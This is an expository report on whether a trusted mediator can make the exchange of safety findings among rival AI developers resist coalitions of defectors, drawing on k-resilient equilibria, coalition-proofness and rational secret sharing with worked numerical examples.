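# Can a trusted mediator make safety-information exchange between rival AI developers resist coalitions of defectors?

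## What are a trusted mediator and a k-resilient equilibrium?

Competing companies that develop advanced AI systems each come across safety-relevant information that the others could use, such as a vulnerability in software they all run, a threat from a group of attackers, or a dangerous capability found in testing. In this report, a finding is any such piece of information. Suppose that five rivals each hold findings, and a third party offers to collect and relay them. Each developer can then report honestly or hold something back. Two or three of them might also agree in private to withhold findings together, send in false ones, or use what they receive against the others.

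In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, the third party is called a mediator. An arrangement is a k-resilient equilibrium if no group of up to k participants can gain by departing from it. The concern with groups goes back to Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*, published in 1959 and reprinted in a 2025 collection. From 2006 on, computer scientists combined it with the theory of mediators. They had met much the same problem in networks, where several parties want to compute something together but don't trust one another, and some may collude.

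### Players, types and strategies

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) builds on the Bayesian game, the standard model for players who hold private information. The game has players numbered 1 to n, and each player i has a set of possible actions and a set of possible types, where a type is whatever i privately knows. A probability distribution, known to all players, gives the probability of each combination of types. A utility function $u_i$ gives player i's payoff as a number that depends on everyone's types and actions. The types are drawn at random from the distribution, each player sees only its own, and then all players simultaneously choose one action each.

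For the five developers, a type is the set of findings a developer holds, which may be empty. The actions include patching a system, postponing a release, carrying on as before, and exploiting a weakness in a rival's product. The shared probability distribution is a demanding assumption here, since it means that every developer knows how likely its rivals are to hold findings of each kind.

A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have, possibly with some randomness. A strategy profile, written σ, lists one strategy for every player. Players don't know each other's types, so they compare strategies by expected utility, which is the average payoff weighted by the probabilities of the types and of any random choices. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its expected utility by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that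 every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise, but there is no comparable guarantee of an equilibrium that groups of players can't gain by deviating from together.

### The mediator and the three games

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) describes a mediator as a communication device that works in stages. At each stage, every player sends the mediator a message, which may be empty. The mediator applies a fixed function to all the messages it has received so far, and perhaps some random bits, and sends each player an output. Each player then makes its move in the game or waits for the next stage.

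"Trusted" here means only that the players know the function and can rely on the mediator to compute it correctly and pass on nothing else. The mediator has no stake in the outcome, and it cannot inspect a developer's files, fine a liar or change anyone's payoff. It can only make what one player hears depend on what others have sent. Many functions are still possible. A mediator for findings could relay every report to everyone, relay a vulnerability only to developers who run the affected software, or reveal only that two developers have found the same flaw.

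In Byzantine agreement, a classic problem in distributed computing, a general wants to tell a group of soldiers to attack or retreat. The general or some of the soldiers may be traitors, and all the loyal ones must reach the same decision. Halpern (2008) points out in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that a mediator makes this trivial, because the general sends it the order and it sends the same order to every soldier. Without a mediator, a traitor can tell different soldiers different things.

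To compare life with and without a mediator, the literature distinguishes three games.

- The underlying game is the Bayesian game itself, with its types, actions and payoffs.
- The mediator game adds a mediator, with whom the players exchange messages before they act.
- The cheap-talk game has no mediator of that kind. The players talk among themselves before they act. The talk is "cheap" in the economist's sense that it costs nothing and binds nobody.

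Payoffs in all three depend only on the types and on the actions in the underlying game, so what players say affects payoffs only by changing what someone then does. If disclosure hurts a developer, for example because a rival copies its work or a customer leaves, the underlying game has to include copying or leaving as an action. Otherwise the payoffs won't reflect the harm.

Abraham and colleagues treat the cheap-talk game as a mediator game in which the mediator only forwards each message to its addressee. They also drop an assumption economists often make, that all players stop talking at a commonly known moment and then act simultaneously. In their version, one player may already have acted while others are still exchanging messages, which surely describes companies better.

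A cheap-talk strategy profile implements a profile in the mediator game if, for every combination of types, the two produce the same probabilities over combinations of actions in the underlying game. The communication that leads to those actions may be entirely different. If the mediator needed one message from each player, the players on their own may need many rounds of encrypted exchanges.

Geffner and Halpern (2023) explain in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* that two ideas from economics are special cases of the mediator game. In a correlated equilibrium, the players tell the mediator nothing, and it recommends an action to each of them. In a communication equilibrium, they first report their types, and the recommendations depend on the reports. A player can cheat this second kind of mediator by misreporting its type, as a developer does when it conceals a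 finding. It can also ignore or twist the recommendation, as a developer does when it receives a warning about a shared vulnerability and uses it to attack a rival. An arrangement has to prevent both kinds of cheating, because a coalition can combine them.

### What a coalition can do

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but a group may still gain by deviating together. Geffner and Halpern illustrate this with a small game in which each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If at least n − 1 of them choose 0, everybody gets 0. If two or more choose 1, those players get 1 each and everyone else gets −1. Everyone choosing 0 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but any two players gain by switching to 1 together.

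Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium. A lone player who switches to 1 leaves n − 1 players on 0, so its payoff stays at 0. But any two players who switch together raise their payoffs to 1 each, and the rest drop to −1.

The same game also has an equilibrium that resists coalitions of any size. If everyone chooses 1, everyone gets 1, which is the highest payoff in the game, so no coalition can gain by deviating. The failure is therefore in the profile where everyone chooses 0, not in the game itself. This distinction matters because a mediator may help players reach a better equilibrium if the game has one, but cannot do so if it has none.

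To turn this into a definition, let K be a coalition, $\sigma_{-K}$ the strategies of the players outside it, and $\tau_K$ any other strategies that the members of K might adopt. The members can pool their private information, so their expected payoffs should take account of all their types together, written $t_K$. A profile σ is **k-resilient** if, for every coalition K of at most k players, every $t_K$ and every $\tau_K$,

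$$u_i(t_K, (\tau_K, \sigma_{-K})) \le u_i(t_K, \sigma) \quad \text{for at least one } i \in K.$$

This means that no coalition of up to k players can deviate so that all its members gain. The profile is **strongly k-resilient** if the inequality holds for every i in K, so that no deviation by the coalition benefits any of its members. For k = 1, both conditions are equivalent to Nash equilibrium. Both also have approximate versions, which allow gains smaller than a chosen ε.

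The term "k-resilient" has been used for two different conditions. In 2006 Abraham and colleagues used it for the strict condition, under which no member may gain. By 2018 Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, were using it for the weaker condition and calling the strict one "strongly k-resilient". Other papers, including *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024), have kept the older usage. Game theorists outside this line of work call the weaker condition k-strong equilibrium. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, also study an intermediate condition, which they call super strong, and Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, discuss another, based on the coalition's total gain. In the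 table, each condition implies all those above it.

| No coalition of up to k players can... | Name |
|---|---|
| raise every member's payoff | k-resilient; k-strong in Braggion and colleagues |
| raise one member's payoff without lowering another's | k-super strong |
| raise the sum of its members' payoffs | sum-strong, for coalitions of bounded size |
| raise even one member's payoff, whatever happens to the rest | strongly k-resilient; plain "k-resilient" in 2006 |

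Abraham and colleagues gave several reasons in 2006 for considering deviations that leave some of the deviators worse off. One player may effectively control the others, as when an attacker hijacks several machines in a network. One player may also threaten the others, or gain so much that it can persuade them to go along, perhaps by promising side payments. Abraham and colleagues also had a technical motive. They wanted to prove that certain arrangements are possible, and such a result is stronger if the arrangement meets a harder test.

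Side payments are easy to picture among companies. Suppose that developer A would gain 10 from a joint false report and its partner B would lose 2. The weaker definition does not rule out this deviation, because B does not gain. But if A paid B 3, A would still gain 7 and B would gain 1. Abraham and colleagues concede that a fuller model would include such payments in the utilities. Everyone in the coalition would then gain, so the weaker definition would rule out the deviation too. In practice, however, whoever designs the exchange may not know which payments are possible, as they might take forms such as cheap computing power or a favourable licence.

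Another game with 0s and 1s, from Halpern, can illustrate the difference between controlling another player and paying one. If everyone plays 0, each player gets 1. If exactly two players play 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get 0. In every other case, everyone gets 0. Suppose players A and B play 1 and everybody else plays 0. No coalition can make all its members better off, because A and B already have the maximum and the others cannot improve their payoffs while A and B keep playing 1. The profile is therefore k-resilient for every k, but it is not strongly 2-resilient. If A switches to 0 and another player, C, switches to 1, C's payoff rises from 0 to 2 and A's falls from 2 to 0. The pair's total stays the same, so C could not profit by paying A to switch and would have to force A instead. For developers, strong resilience therefore matters most where one company owns a large share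 of another or has broken into its systems. A condition on a coalition's total gains would already deal with bribery.

The bound k on coalition size reflects how hard it is to form and coordinate large coalitions. But with five developers, a coalition of two is 40 percent of the players, and it is not hard to organise.

### Conspirators who talk

Players in a coalition can agree on a plan in advance, and they can also keep talking after they learn their types. An example in the 2007 paper by Abraham and colleagues shows that this later communication can break an equilibrium that withstands advance planning alone.

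The game has four players. Players 1 and 2 each have a type that is 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely, and players 3 and 4 have no private information. Players 3 and 4 can guess player 1's type by playing 0 or 1, or they can play PASS. Any player can also play PUNISH, which gives everybody −1. If nobody does, a correct guess gives the guesser 5, a wrong guess gives −5, and passing gives 1. Players 1 and 2 do not guess. Both receive player 3's payoff if player 2's type is 0, and player 4's payoff if it is 1.

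When all four play PASS, each gets 1. This outcome is stable as long as nobody talks. Player 3 has a 50% chance of guessing the type correctly, so guessing gives 0 on average, less than the 1 from passing. A plan made in advance does not help, because player 3 still does not know the type.

If player 1 sends player 3 a single message revealing its type, player 3 plays that number and gets 5 for certain. Players 1 and 2 get 5 if player 2's type is 0 and otherwise get the 1 that player 4 earns by passing, for an average of 3. (Abraham and colleagues print 2.5, but the payoffs they list give 3. Both are more than 1.) Abraham and colleagues describe this as a deviation by players 1, 2 and 3, but player 2 contributes nothing to it, so players 1 and 3 could carry it out alone.

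In a second version of the game, players 1 and 2 get −5 if the wrong player guesses, meaning player 4 when player 2's type is 0 or player 3 when it is 1. A single message from player 1 to player 3 no longer helps players 1 and 2, since they would get 5 half the time and −5 the other half. All three can still average 3 by using two messages in sequence. Player 2 tells player 1 its type, and player 1 passes its own type to player 3 only if player 2's type is 0. If player 3 hears nothing, it passes. Player 2 could instead write to player 3 directly, but once player 3 knew player 1's type, it would do best to act on it every time, at its partners' expense. Sending player 2's type through player 1 prevents this because player 3 learns player 1's type only when player 2's type is 0.

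The lesson of the game carries over fairly easily to rival companies. Colluders may gain more from combining two pieces of information that are harmless apart than from making a joint plan. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the members of a coalition communicate privately and without limit, and call a strategy profile resilient only if it withstands this. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gets much the same effect by requiring resilience in the cheap-talk extension of the game. A mediator for safety findings should also expect private communication, since it can promise not to carry messages between conspirators but can't stop them from contacting each other directly.

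### Players with unknown aims

Resilience protects only against players who deviate because they gain from it. It does not protect against a developer that has a motive nobody has thought of, whose staff make mistakes, or whose systems an outsider controls. Real systems regularly include players who deviate for reasons other than gain. Abraham and colleagues note that a selfish user of the file-sharing network Gnutella has no reason to share anything, and almost 70 percent of users did not. Yet nearly half of all responses came from the top 1 percent of sharing hosts. Those users' generosity did no harm, but it was no easier to predict from the assumed payoffs than sabotage would have been.

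The corresponding safeguard concerns the players who do not deviate. A profile σ is **t-immune** if, for every set T of at most t players, every strategy $\tau_T$ they might adopt and every player i outside T,

$$u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ge u_i(\sigma).$$

Whatever up to t players do, then, they cannot make any of the others worse off than in equilibrium.

An equilibrium can be resilient to coalitions of every size and still fail this test. Halpern imagines n agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, since 2 is the most anyone can get. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays to 0. Suppose each of the others leaves independently with the same probability. With five agents, staying is the better choice only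 if that probability is below about 16 percent. With fifty agents, the threshold falls to about 1.4 percent.

A profile is **(k,t)-robust** if it is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever up to t players outside the coalition do. The coalition must be unable to gain even if these players actively help it, including by sharing their private information and sacrificing their own payoffs. A (1,0)-robust equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a (k,0)-robust equilibrium is a k-resilient one.

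Strict immunity is a demanding requirement for an exchange of findings, because the benefit of joining comes from the others' reports. If only one developer knows of a vulnerability and, for whatever reason, keeps silent, the others lose a warning they would have had in equilibrium and are worse off. No mediator can then achieve strict 1-immunity, since it cannot relay a report that nobody has sent. Abraham and colleagues faced a version of this problem in 2006. Their results for t unpredictable players assume that an answer computed from slightly wrong inputs is good enough, as it is for the average or median of a large data set. That assumption suits a mediator that publishes statistics on how often certain attacks occur, and it suits findings that several developers have made independently, but it does not hold for a critical report that only one developer can provide.

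### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

Aumann's strong equilibrium is the oldest of these ideas. It is the same as the weaker form of k-resilience, except that it does not limit the size of coalitions. No coalition, even one of all the players, can deviate in a way that benefits every member. The outcome must therefore be efficient in the sense that the players have no alternative they all prefer.

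Many game theorists have found this too demanding, because it requires resistance even to coalitions whose members would immediately betray one another. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement among such players must be self-enforcing, including an agreement to deviate. A coalition-proof equilibrium therefore has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations. Moreno and Wooders (1996) call a deviation self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition has a further deviation that is both profitable and self-enforcing. The definition is recursive, starting with single players and building up to pairs, triples and larger coalitions.

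Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because it withstands all coalition deviations, including the stable ones, though the reverse is not true. Which standard suits AI developers depends on what would keep conspirators to their agreement. Two companies could hardly ask a court to enforce an agreement to deceive a safety exchange, which favors the weaker standard, coalition-proofness. But if they deal with each other for years, or one holds shares in the other, an agreement that looks unstable in theory can last. A k-resilient exchange meets either standard against coalitions of up to k members, but such exchanges are harder to find.

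### Games with no resilient equilibrium

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a Nash equilibrium but no 2-resilient equilibrium. In the version Liu and colleagues use, two players who cooperate get 0.6 each, two who defect get 0.2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better to defect whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not 2-resilient, because the two players can raise their payoffs from 0.2 to 0.6 by switching to cooperation together.

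A mediator that recommends moves does not help, because Liu and colleagues prove that the game has no strong correlated equilibrium either. If the mediator sometimes tells a player to cooperate, that player has a reason to disobey, and if it always tells both to defect, they have a reason to disobey together. Mutual defection is still coalition-proof, since each player would break a pact to cooperate if they expected the other to keep it. If reporting a finding is like cooperating in this game, the coalition that upsets the equilibrium consists of honest reporters, and the main problem for safety is that their pact does not hold, rather than that the equilibrium lacks resilience.

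Braggion and colleagues observe that many games have no strong equilibrium, and Halpern states that a (k,t)-robust equilibrium need not exist except in the case of (1,0). Randomising usually does not help. Braggion and colleagues prove that a game with randomly drawn payoffs has probability zero of having a strong equilibrium in which at least one player randomises. The same holds when only pairs can deviate. Their theorem assumes that players randomise independently, so it does not cover a mediator that coordinates their moves.

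A small increase in k can determine whether a k-resilient equilibrium exists, even where players mostly want the same thing. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) studies games in which players try to match their neighbours in a network. These games always have an equilibrium that withstands deviation by any pair, but the paper gives an example with none that withstands deviation by every group of up to three. Coalition-proof equilibrium is a weaker standard, but it too can fail to exist with only three players, and Liu and colleagues show that this remains true when the players may correlate their moves.

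They relax the requirement of perfect stability and look for the profile that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. Such a profile always exists. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone player can gain 0.4 by defecting from mutual cooperation, and the pair can gain 0.4 each by switching from mutual defection to cooperation. A mediator that tosses a coin to decide which player cooperates while the other defects reduces the largest average gain to 0.1. This assumes that players decide whether to follow the mediator before they learn the result of the toss. A player who has already been told to cooperate could gain 0.2 by refusing.

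### Two separate questions

Anyone setting up an exchange of findings has to ask whether honest reporting to a trusted mediator is k-resilient. The answer depends on what a developer gains from its rivals' findings, what it loses by giving away its own, and what a coalition could do with both. Abraham and colleagues stress that honest reporting is not always k-resilient, and cite the case of parity, where the players want to know whether the number of 1s among their private values is odd or even. A player who lies about its own value gives everyone else the wrong answer and can still work out the right one, so even a perfect mediator cannot make honest reporting k-resilient if players prefer to be the only ones who know.

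The other question is whether the developers could reach the same outcome without the mediator, by talking among themselves. This would be useful because, as Abraham and colleagues note, three companies in a negotiation can hire an auditing firm, but a shifting group of parties may lack the time to engage one or may not find one they all trust. Their theorems show that if the game with a mediator has a robust equilibrium, and there are enough players or other favourable conditions, then some cheap-talk strategy implements that equilibrium. The existence of the equilibrium is an assumption of these theorems, so it has to be established separately.

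Players can reach any cheap-talk equilibrium in a mediator game too, because they can ignore the mediator and talk, but the reverse does not always hold. So if no mediator, under any rule, can make honest reporting k-resilient, no protocol among the developers can either, whatever cryptography it uses.

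## How can a mediator make it rational to reveal a secret?

Most results about mediators apply to games in general, but rational secret sharing is specifically about exchanging information. Each player holds one piece of a secret, which is useless on its own, and wants to learn the secret but would prefer that the others didn't. The five developers are in a similar position, and the game is simple enough to compare its assumptions one at a time with real findings.

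### Splitting a secret

The method of splitting a secret dates from 1979. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. Doing this with padlocks would take 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

Shamir's alternative relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and m points a polynomial of degree m − 1. To let any m of n people recover a secret number, an issuer picks a random polynomial f of degree m − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives f(1) to the first person, f(2) to the second, and so on. These values are the shares, and m is the threshold.

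Suppose the secret is 7 and the threshold is three. The issuer draws 4 and 2 at random as the other coefficients, which gives

$$f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x^2.$$

All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are then f(1) = 2, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 4. Three people with these positions recover the secret by computing

$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 6 - 3 + 4 = 7.$$

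Without the third share, the first two people know only that the secret equals 3 plus that share. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they learn nothing about the secret from their own shares.

### Why players keep their shares

Shamir's scheme lets players combine their shares but gives them no reason to hand them over. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked what self-interested players would do. They assumed that payoffs depend only on who learns the secret, and that each player wants first to learn it and second for as few others as possible to learn it.

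Suppose all players are meant to announce their shares at the same moment. If at least m − 1 others do so, a player who stays silent can still complete the secret with its own share. If fewer do, it cannot learn the secret whatever it does. Announcing therefore never helps the announcer, and if exactly m − 1 others announce, announcing lets those others learn the secret too. Silence thus weakly dominates announcing, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better.

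If all n shares are needed to recover the secret, universal announcement is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who stays silent while everyone else announces learns the secret alone. With a lower threshold, it is an equilibrium. For example, if the threshold is three and four of five developers announce, everyone still learns the secret, so the fifth gains nothing by staying silent. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, overlook this case when they describe silence as the only equilibrium. Halpern and Teague acknowledge the equilibrium but consider it unreasonable. They require the recommended strategies to survive a stricter test, which removes every weakly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is weakly dominated among those left, and so on.

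No protocol with a commonly known last round passes this test. In the last round nobody has a reason to send anything, because others have no later round in which to respond. Once everyone expects silence in the last round, the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. The argument resembles the one for a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, but the proof is much harder because it must show at each step that the test has not already eliminated the strategies that make silence look better. Halpern and Teague note that the result does not hold under a different test, trembling-hand equilibrium, which requires strategies to remain sensible when players make small mistakes.

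Their solution was to make the last round unpredictable. In a first sketch, each of three players tosses a coin and sends its share only if the coin lands heads. Afterwards everyone reveals their coins, and the game ends if anyone has cheated. A player who tossed heads and stays silent learns the secret alone only if both others also tossed heads, which has probability 1/4 with fair coins. Otherwise the others catch the cheat and nobody learns the secret. But when two coins land heads and one lands tails, the player with tails learns the secret alone without cheating. The final version prevents this by having the players first exchange scrambled bits, so that nobody sends a share when exactly two coins land heads. If each coin lands heads with probability α, this version takes $5/\alpha^3$ rounds on average.

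Halpern and Teague also claimed that no such protocol exists for two players, but *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) presented one. Abraham and colleagues found another and traced Halpern and Teague's mistake to an unstated assumption that players know when they are sending a share that counts.

### The mediator's lottery

In *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, Ong, Parkes and colleagues describe an easy solution that uses a trusted mediator. The mediator collects the players' shares of the secret and announces the secret if and only if every player has sent one. A player who withholds its share therefore doesn't learn the secret either.

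Abraham and colleagues use a slower procedure so that the players can later carry it out without the mediator. It assumes that the issuer has signed every share, so nobody can pass off a false one, and that everybody knows the secret is not 0.

1. Each player sends its signed share to the mediator. If a share is missing or its signature is wrong, the mediator stops for good.
2. The mediator secretly decides whether the round is real, which has probability α, or a dummy. It also draws a new random polynomial g with g(0) = 0. In a real round it sets h = f + g, so that h(0) is the secret. In a dummy round it sets h = g, so that h(0) is 0.
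3. The mediator sends each player i the number h(i) and nothing else.
4. The players all send each other their numbers at the same time and compute h(0). If the result is not 0, it is the secret and they are done. If it is 0, they tell the mediator that they are ready, and it begins another round from step 2.
5. If anyone fails to send a number, all the others stop for good.

In the example with secret 7, suppose the mediator draws g(x) = 5x + x². In a dummy round the three players receive 6, 3 and 2, and the recovery formula gives 18 − 9 + 2 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. In a real round they receive 8, 4 and 6, and the formula gives 24 − 12 + 6 = 18, which is 7. Because the mediator draws a new random g each round, one player's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 in either kind of round. Even two players who compare their numbers can't tell a real round from a dummy, so they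 have to decide whether to send them before they know if cheating would benefit them.

The right value of α depends on three payoffs. Let u(all) be a player's payoff if everyone learns the secret, u(none) its payoff if nobody does, and b the best payoff it could hope for, usually from learning the secret alone or with its partners. A player who stays silent gets at most b if the round is real. If it is a dummy, the game ends and the player gets u(none). A player who follows the rules gets u(all), because a real round eventually comes. Silence therefore does not pay if

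$$\alpha b + (1-\alpha)\,u(\text{none}) \le u(\text{all}),$$

which rearranges to

$$\alpha \le \frac{u(\text{all}) - u(\text{none})}{b - u(\text{none})}.$$

Suppose u(all) is 6, u(none) is 0 and b is 10. Then α can be at most 0.6, and the exchange takes about 1.7 rounds on average (1/0.6). If b is 60, α can be at most 0.1 and the average rises to 10 rounds. The exchange takes longer when a player values exclusive knowledge more, because real rounds have to be rarer. Halpern and Teague's protocol, which has no mediator, is far slower with the same payoffs, needing about 30 rounds when b is 10 and 320 when b is 60. However, each of its rounds is a single exchange of messages, while each of the mediator's rounds contains several.

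Some delay is unavoidable, at least for two players. Asharov and Lindell prove in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* that any protocol that gives two players a reason to cooperate needs more than $1/(8\sqrt{\beta})$ rounds on average. Here β is a ratio like the limit on α, but with the payoff from staying ignorant while the other player learns the secret in place of u(none). If that payoff is also 0 and b is 60,000, β is 0.0001 and the bound is 12.5 rounds, while the mediator's lottery would take 10,000. The bound grows only with the square root of b, so it does not rule out much faster protocols, but no single protocol can work for all values of b.

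To choose α, the mediator has to know these payoffs, or at least a limit on them. Halpern and Teague thought this assumption not unreasonable in practice. Asharov and Lindell call it very problematic, since a player may not know its own payoffs, or may have reason to misstate them. The second view seems more realistic for developers. A developer can hardly put a number on being the only one to know of a flaw in everybody's software, and would have little reason to tell a mediator that number if it could. If the mediator sets α at 0.6 because it believes b is 10, but b is really 60, a silent player can expect 36 instead of 6. Choosing a very small α avoids this mistake but makes the wait longer.

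### Larger coalitions and false numbers

The same calculation applies to coalitions. Members of a coalition smaller than m can't tell from their numbers whether the round is real. Abraham and colleagues prove that the procedure then withstands the coalition in the strong sense, meaning that not even one member gains. If the threshold is n, this holds for every coalition of up to n − 1 players, so four of the five developers could conspire against the fifth and do no better than by following the rules.

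A player can also send a false number instead of staying silent. Suppose player 3 sends 5 instead of 2 in the dummy round above. The others compute 18 − 9 + 5 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, conclude that the secret is 3 and stop. Player 3 recognises the dummy but never learns the secret, so under the assumed payoffs it loses as much as if it had stayed silent. But the other two now believe a wrong answer. Asharov and Lindell argue that a player may well gain more from this than from learning the secret, for instance if acting on false information damages a rival's reputation. A developer might likewise prefer having its competitors work on the wrong flaw to learning about the real one.

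Abraham and colleagues have a remedy that also speeds up the exchange if coalitions contain fewer than half the players. The mediator gives each sender an extra random number and each recipient a pair of numbers for checking the sender's message. A sender who changes its message must guess how to change the extra number to match, and will almost certainly guess wrong if the numbers are large enough. The issuer can also set the threshold low enough that the honest players can recover the secret without the coalition's numbers, so the coalition gains nothing by staying silent. Half of all rounds can then be real. The options for five developers are as follows.

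| Largest coalition | Threshold | What protects the exchange | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | The others can correct a false number | 2, whatever the payoffs |
| 2 | 3 | Checking numbers expose a false number | 2, if the numbers are large enough |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | The lottery | 1/α |
| 4 | 5 | The lottery | 1/α |

For coalitions of two, the required size of the numbers still depends on the payoffs, but it is small. With b at 60, arithmetic modulo any prime above 19 is enough, and a computer can easily use primes with hundreds of digits. The long waits are therefore needed only to protect against coalitions of three or four.

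A high threshold also makes the exchange easier to block. When recovery takes all five shares, any developer can stop it by refusing, and so can an accident that destroys a single share. In the previous section's terms, the arrangement that best resists coalitions is therefore not even 1-immune. Shamir warned in 1979 that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

### Findings have no issuer

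The signatures are the hardest part to apply to safety findings. In secret sharing, an issuer knows the secret, computes the shares and signs them. When a developer finds a vulnerability in its own tests, nobody else knows what it ought to report. A mediator may be able to check a report that comes with a working demonstration, but it can't tell when a developer has withheld a report.

Without a signature, the kind of lie that defeats parity works here too. If the mediator in the example with secret 7 accepts unsigned shares and simply announces the secret, player 3 can report 5 instead of 4. The mediator then announces 8, which the others believe, while player 3 subtracts 1 to get the true secret, 7.

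Abraham and colleagues show how to replace the signatures with checking numbers, which the issuer still has to supply. The shares can go unchecked only when the threshold is at most n − 2k, because honest players then hold enough correct shares to override the false ones. For findings, the equivalent would be several developers independently discovering the same flaw.

Signatures also have a small theoretical weakness. A player can always try to forge one, and although the chance of success is tiny, a large enough prize can make the attempt worthwhile. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, propose ignoring such gains. They count a deviation only if it would be noticeably more likely to earn more on average over a limited number of plays. That seems a sensible way to treat forgery, which is a minor problem compared with the lack of an issuer.

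Abraham and colleagues give an example closer to the developers' situation. Rival companies want to compute joint statistics, such as medians or averages, from their private databases. Other researchers had already built a working system for two parties, but stopping one party from quitting as soon as it had the result remained an open problem. The 2006 method solves this for any number of rational companies and any coalition by treating the result as the secret and releasing it through the lottery.

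The solution protects the release of the result, but it doesn't stop developers from submitting false figures. Suppose five developers have counted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 attacks of some type, for a true average of 30. If the developer that counted 50 reports 0, the published average falls to 20. That developer can add back the missing 10 (50 divided by 5) to get the true average, while its rivals underestimate the threat. Lying is riskier if the mediator publishes the median instead. The same lie would lower the median from 30 to 20, and the liar couldn't work out the true median because it doesn't know the next figure up in the list.

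Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, study the general case, in which players send unsigned inputs to a trusted centre. If players care first about getting the right answer and only then about keeping it from others, whether they tell the truth depends on the function the centre computes. Ashlagi, Klinger and Tennenholtz (2007) extend the analysis to groups and show that some functions are safe against groups of one size but not larger ones. A mediator that computes statistics can therefore discourage some lies by choosing which statistic to compute.

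Such lies would be hard to detect afterwards. *Long-term Data Sharing under Exclusivity Attacks* (2022) examines firms that pool data but want their rivals to end up with worse models than their own. Real data contain so many outliers and fake accounts that a firm has a plausible excuse for altering the data it shares. A developer could probably make similar excuses for the number of attacks it reports, since someone has to decide what counts as an attack.

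### Findings are useful on their own

Unlike a single share of a secret, which is worthless alone, a safety finding is usually useful by itself. A developer that knows of a vulnerability can patch its own systems, or exploit a rival's, without hearing from anyone else. Losing access to the others' findings may still hurt the developer, but the mediator cannot take away the value of what the developer already knows.

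The mediator could make the pooled findings unreadable until everyone cooperates. It could collect the reports, encrypt them as one bundle, give every developer a copy and split the key into shares. As the issuer, the mediator could sign the shares itself, which would let the 2006 procedure govern the bundle's release with its full resistance to coalitions. This arrangement would not ensure that the bundle contains every finding, or only true ones.

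The assumption that everyone would rather learn than not is fairly safe for vulnerabilities, but less so for dangerous capabilities. A developer may have to delay a product if it learns that models like its own can do something dangerous, so it might prefer not to know. Such a developer has no reason to fear the end of the exchange. McGrew, Porter and Shoham add a motive that the basic model leaves out, the wish to keep one's own input private. A developer might be willing to share the industry's total number of weaknesses but not the number in its own systems.

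The model may be too pessimistic for other findings. Desmedt and Slinko point out that Halpern and Teague's assumptions fit a secret like a treasure map, which loses value for each person as more people learn it. They analyse the opposite case, in which recovering the secret benefits everyone equally, whether or not they helped, and helping has a small downside. A warning about attackers who threaten all five developers might fit this case.

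Suppose the warning is worth 6 to each of five developers, helping lowers a developer's payoff by 1, and recovering the secret takes three shares. In one kind of equilibrium, exactly three developers help and get 5 each, while the other two get 6 without helping. In another, nobody helps and everyone gets 0, since no developer can recover the secret alone. This second equilibrium is not 3-resilient, because any three developers gain by agreeing to help. Here the mediator mostly needs to help a coalition form, and the lottery would only delay that.

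### The threat to stop for good

The lottery works only if the players refuse to continue after someone has been silent. If they started again instead, a silent player would get b in a real round and, after a dummy round, still get u(all) later. With b at 60, u(all) at 6 and α at 0.1, silence would be worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4, compared with 6 for following the rules. No value of α above zero would prevent cheating, because delay does not reduce payoffs in the model.

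After a dummy round that ended in silence, every player still wants the secret, including those who are supposed to walk away. Ong and colleagues call the threat to walk away empty, since the players who carry it out also punish themselves. A mediator with a fixed rule can make the threat more believable, because it has no interest in the secret and does not have to give in. For safety findings, though, the rule would be hard to defend, because the mediator would have to deny four developers a warning about an ongoing attack if the fifth had missed a message, perhaps by accident.

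Ong and colleagues rely on a few honest participants instead. The players announce their shares in turn, and if any of the first m − 1 doesn't, everyone after them is supposed to stay silent. A self-interested player near the front then has a reason to speak, because an honest player further back will probably complete the secret for everyone. The players also don't have to send their messages at exactly the same time, which Ong and colleagues consider a strong and perhaps unrealistic requirement.

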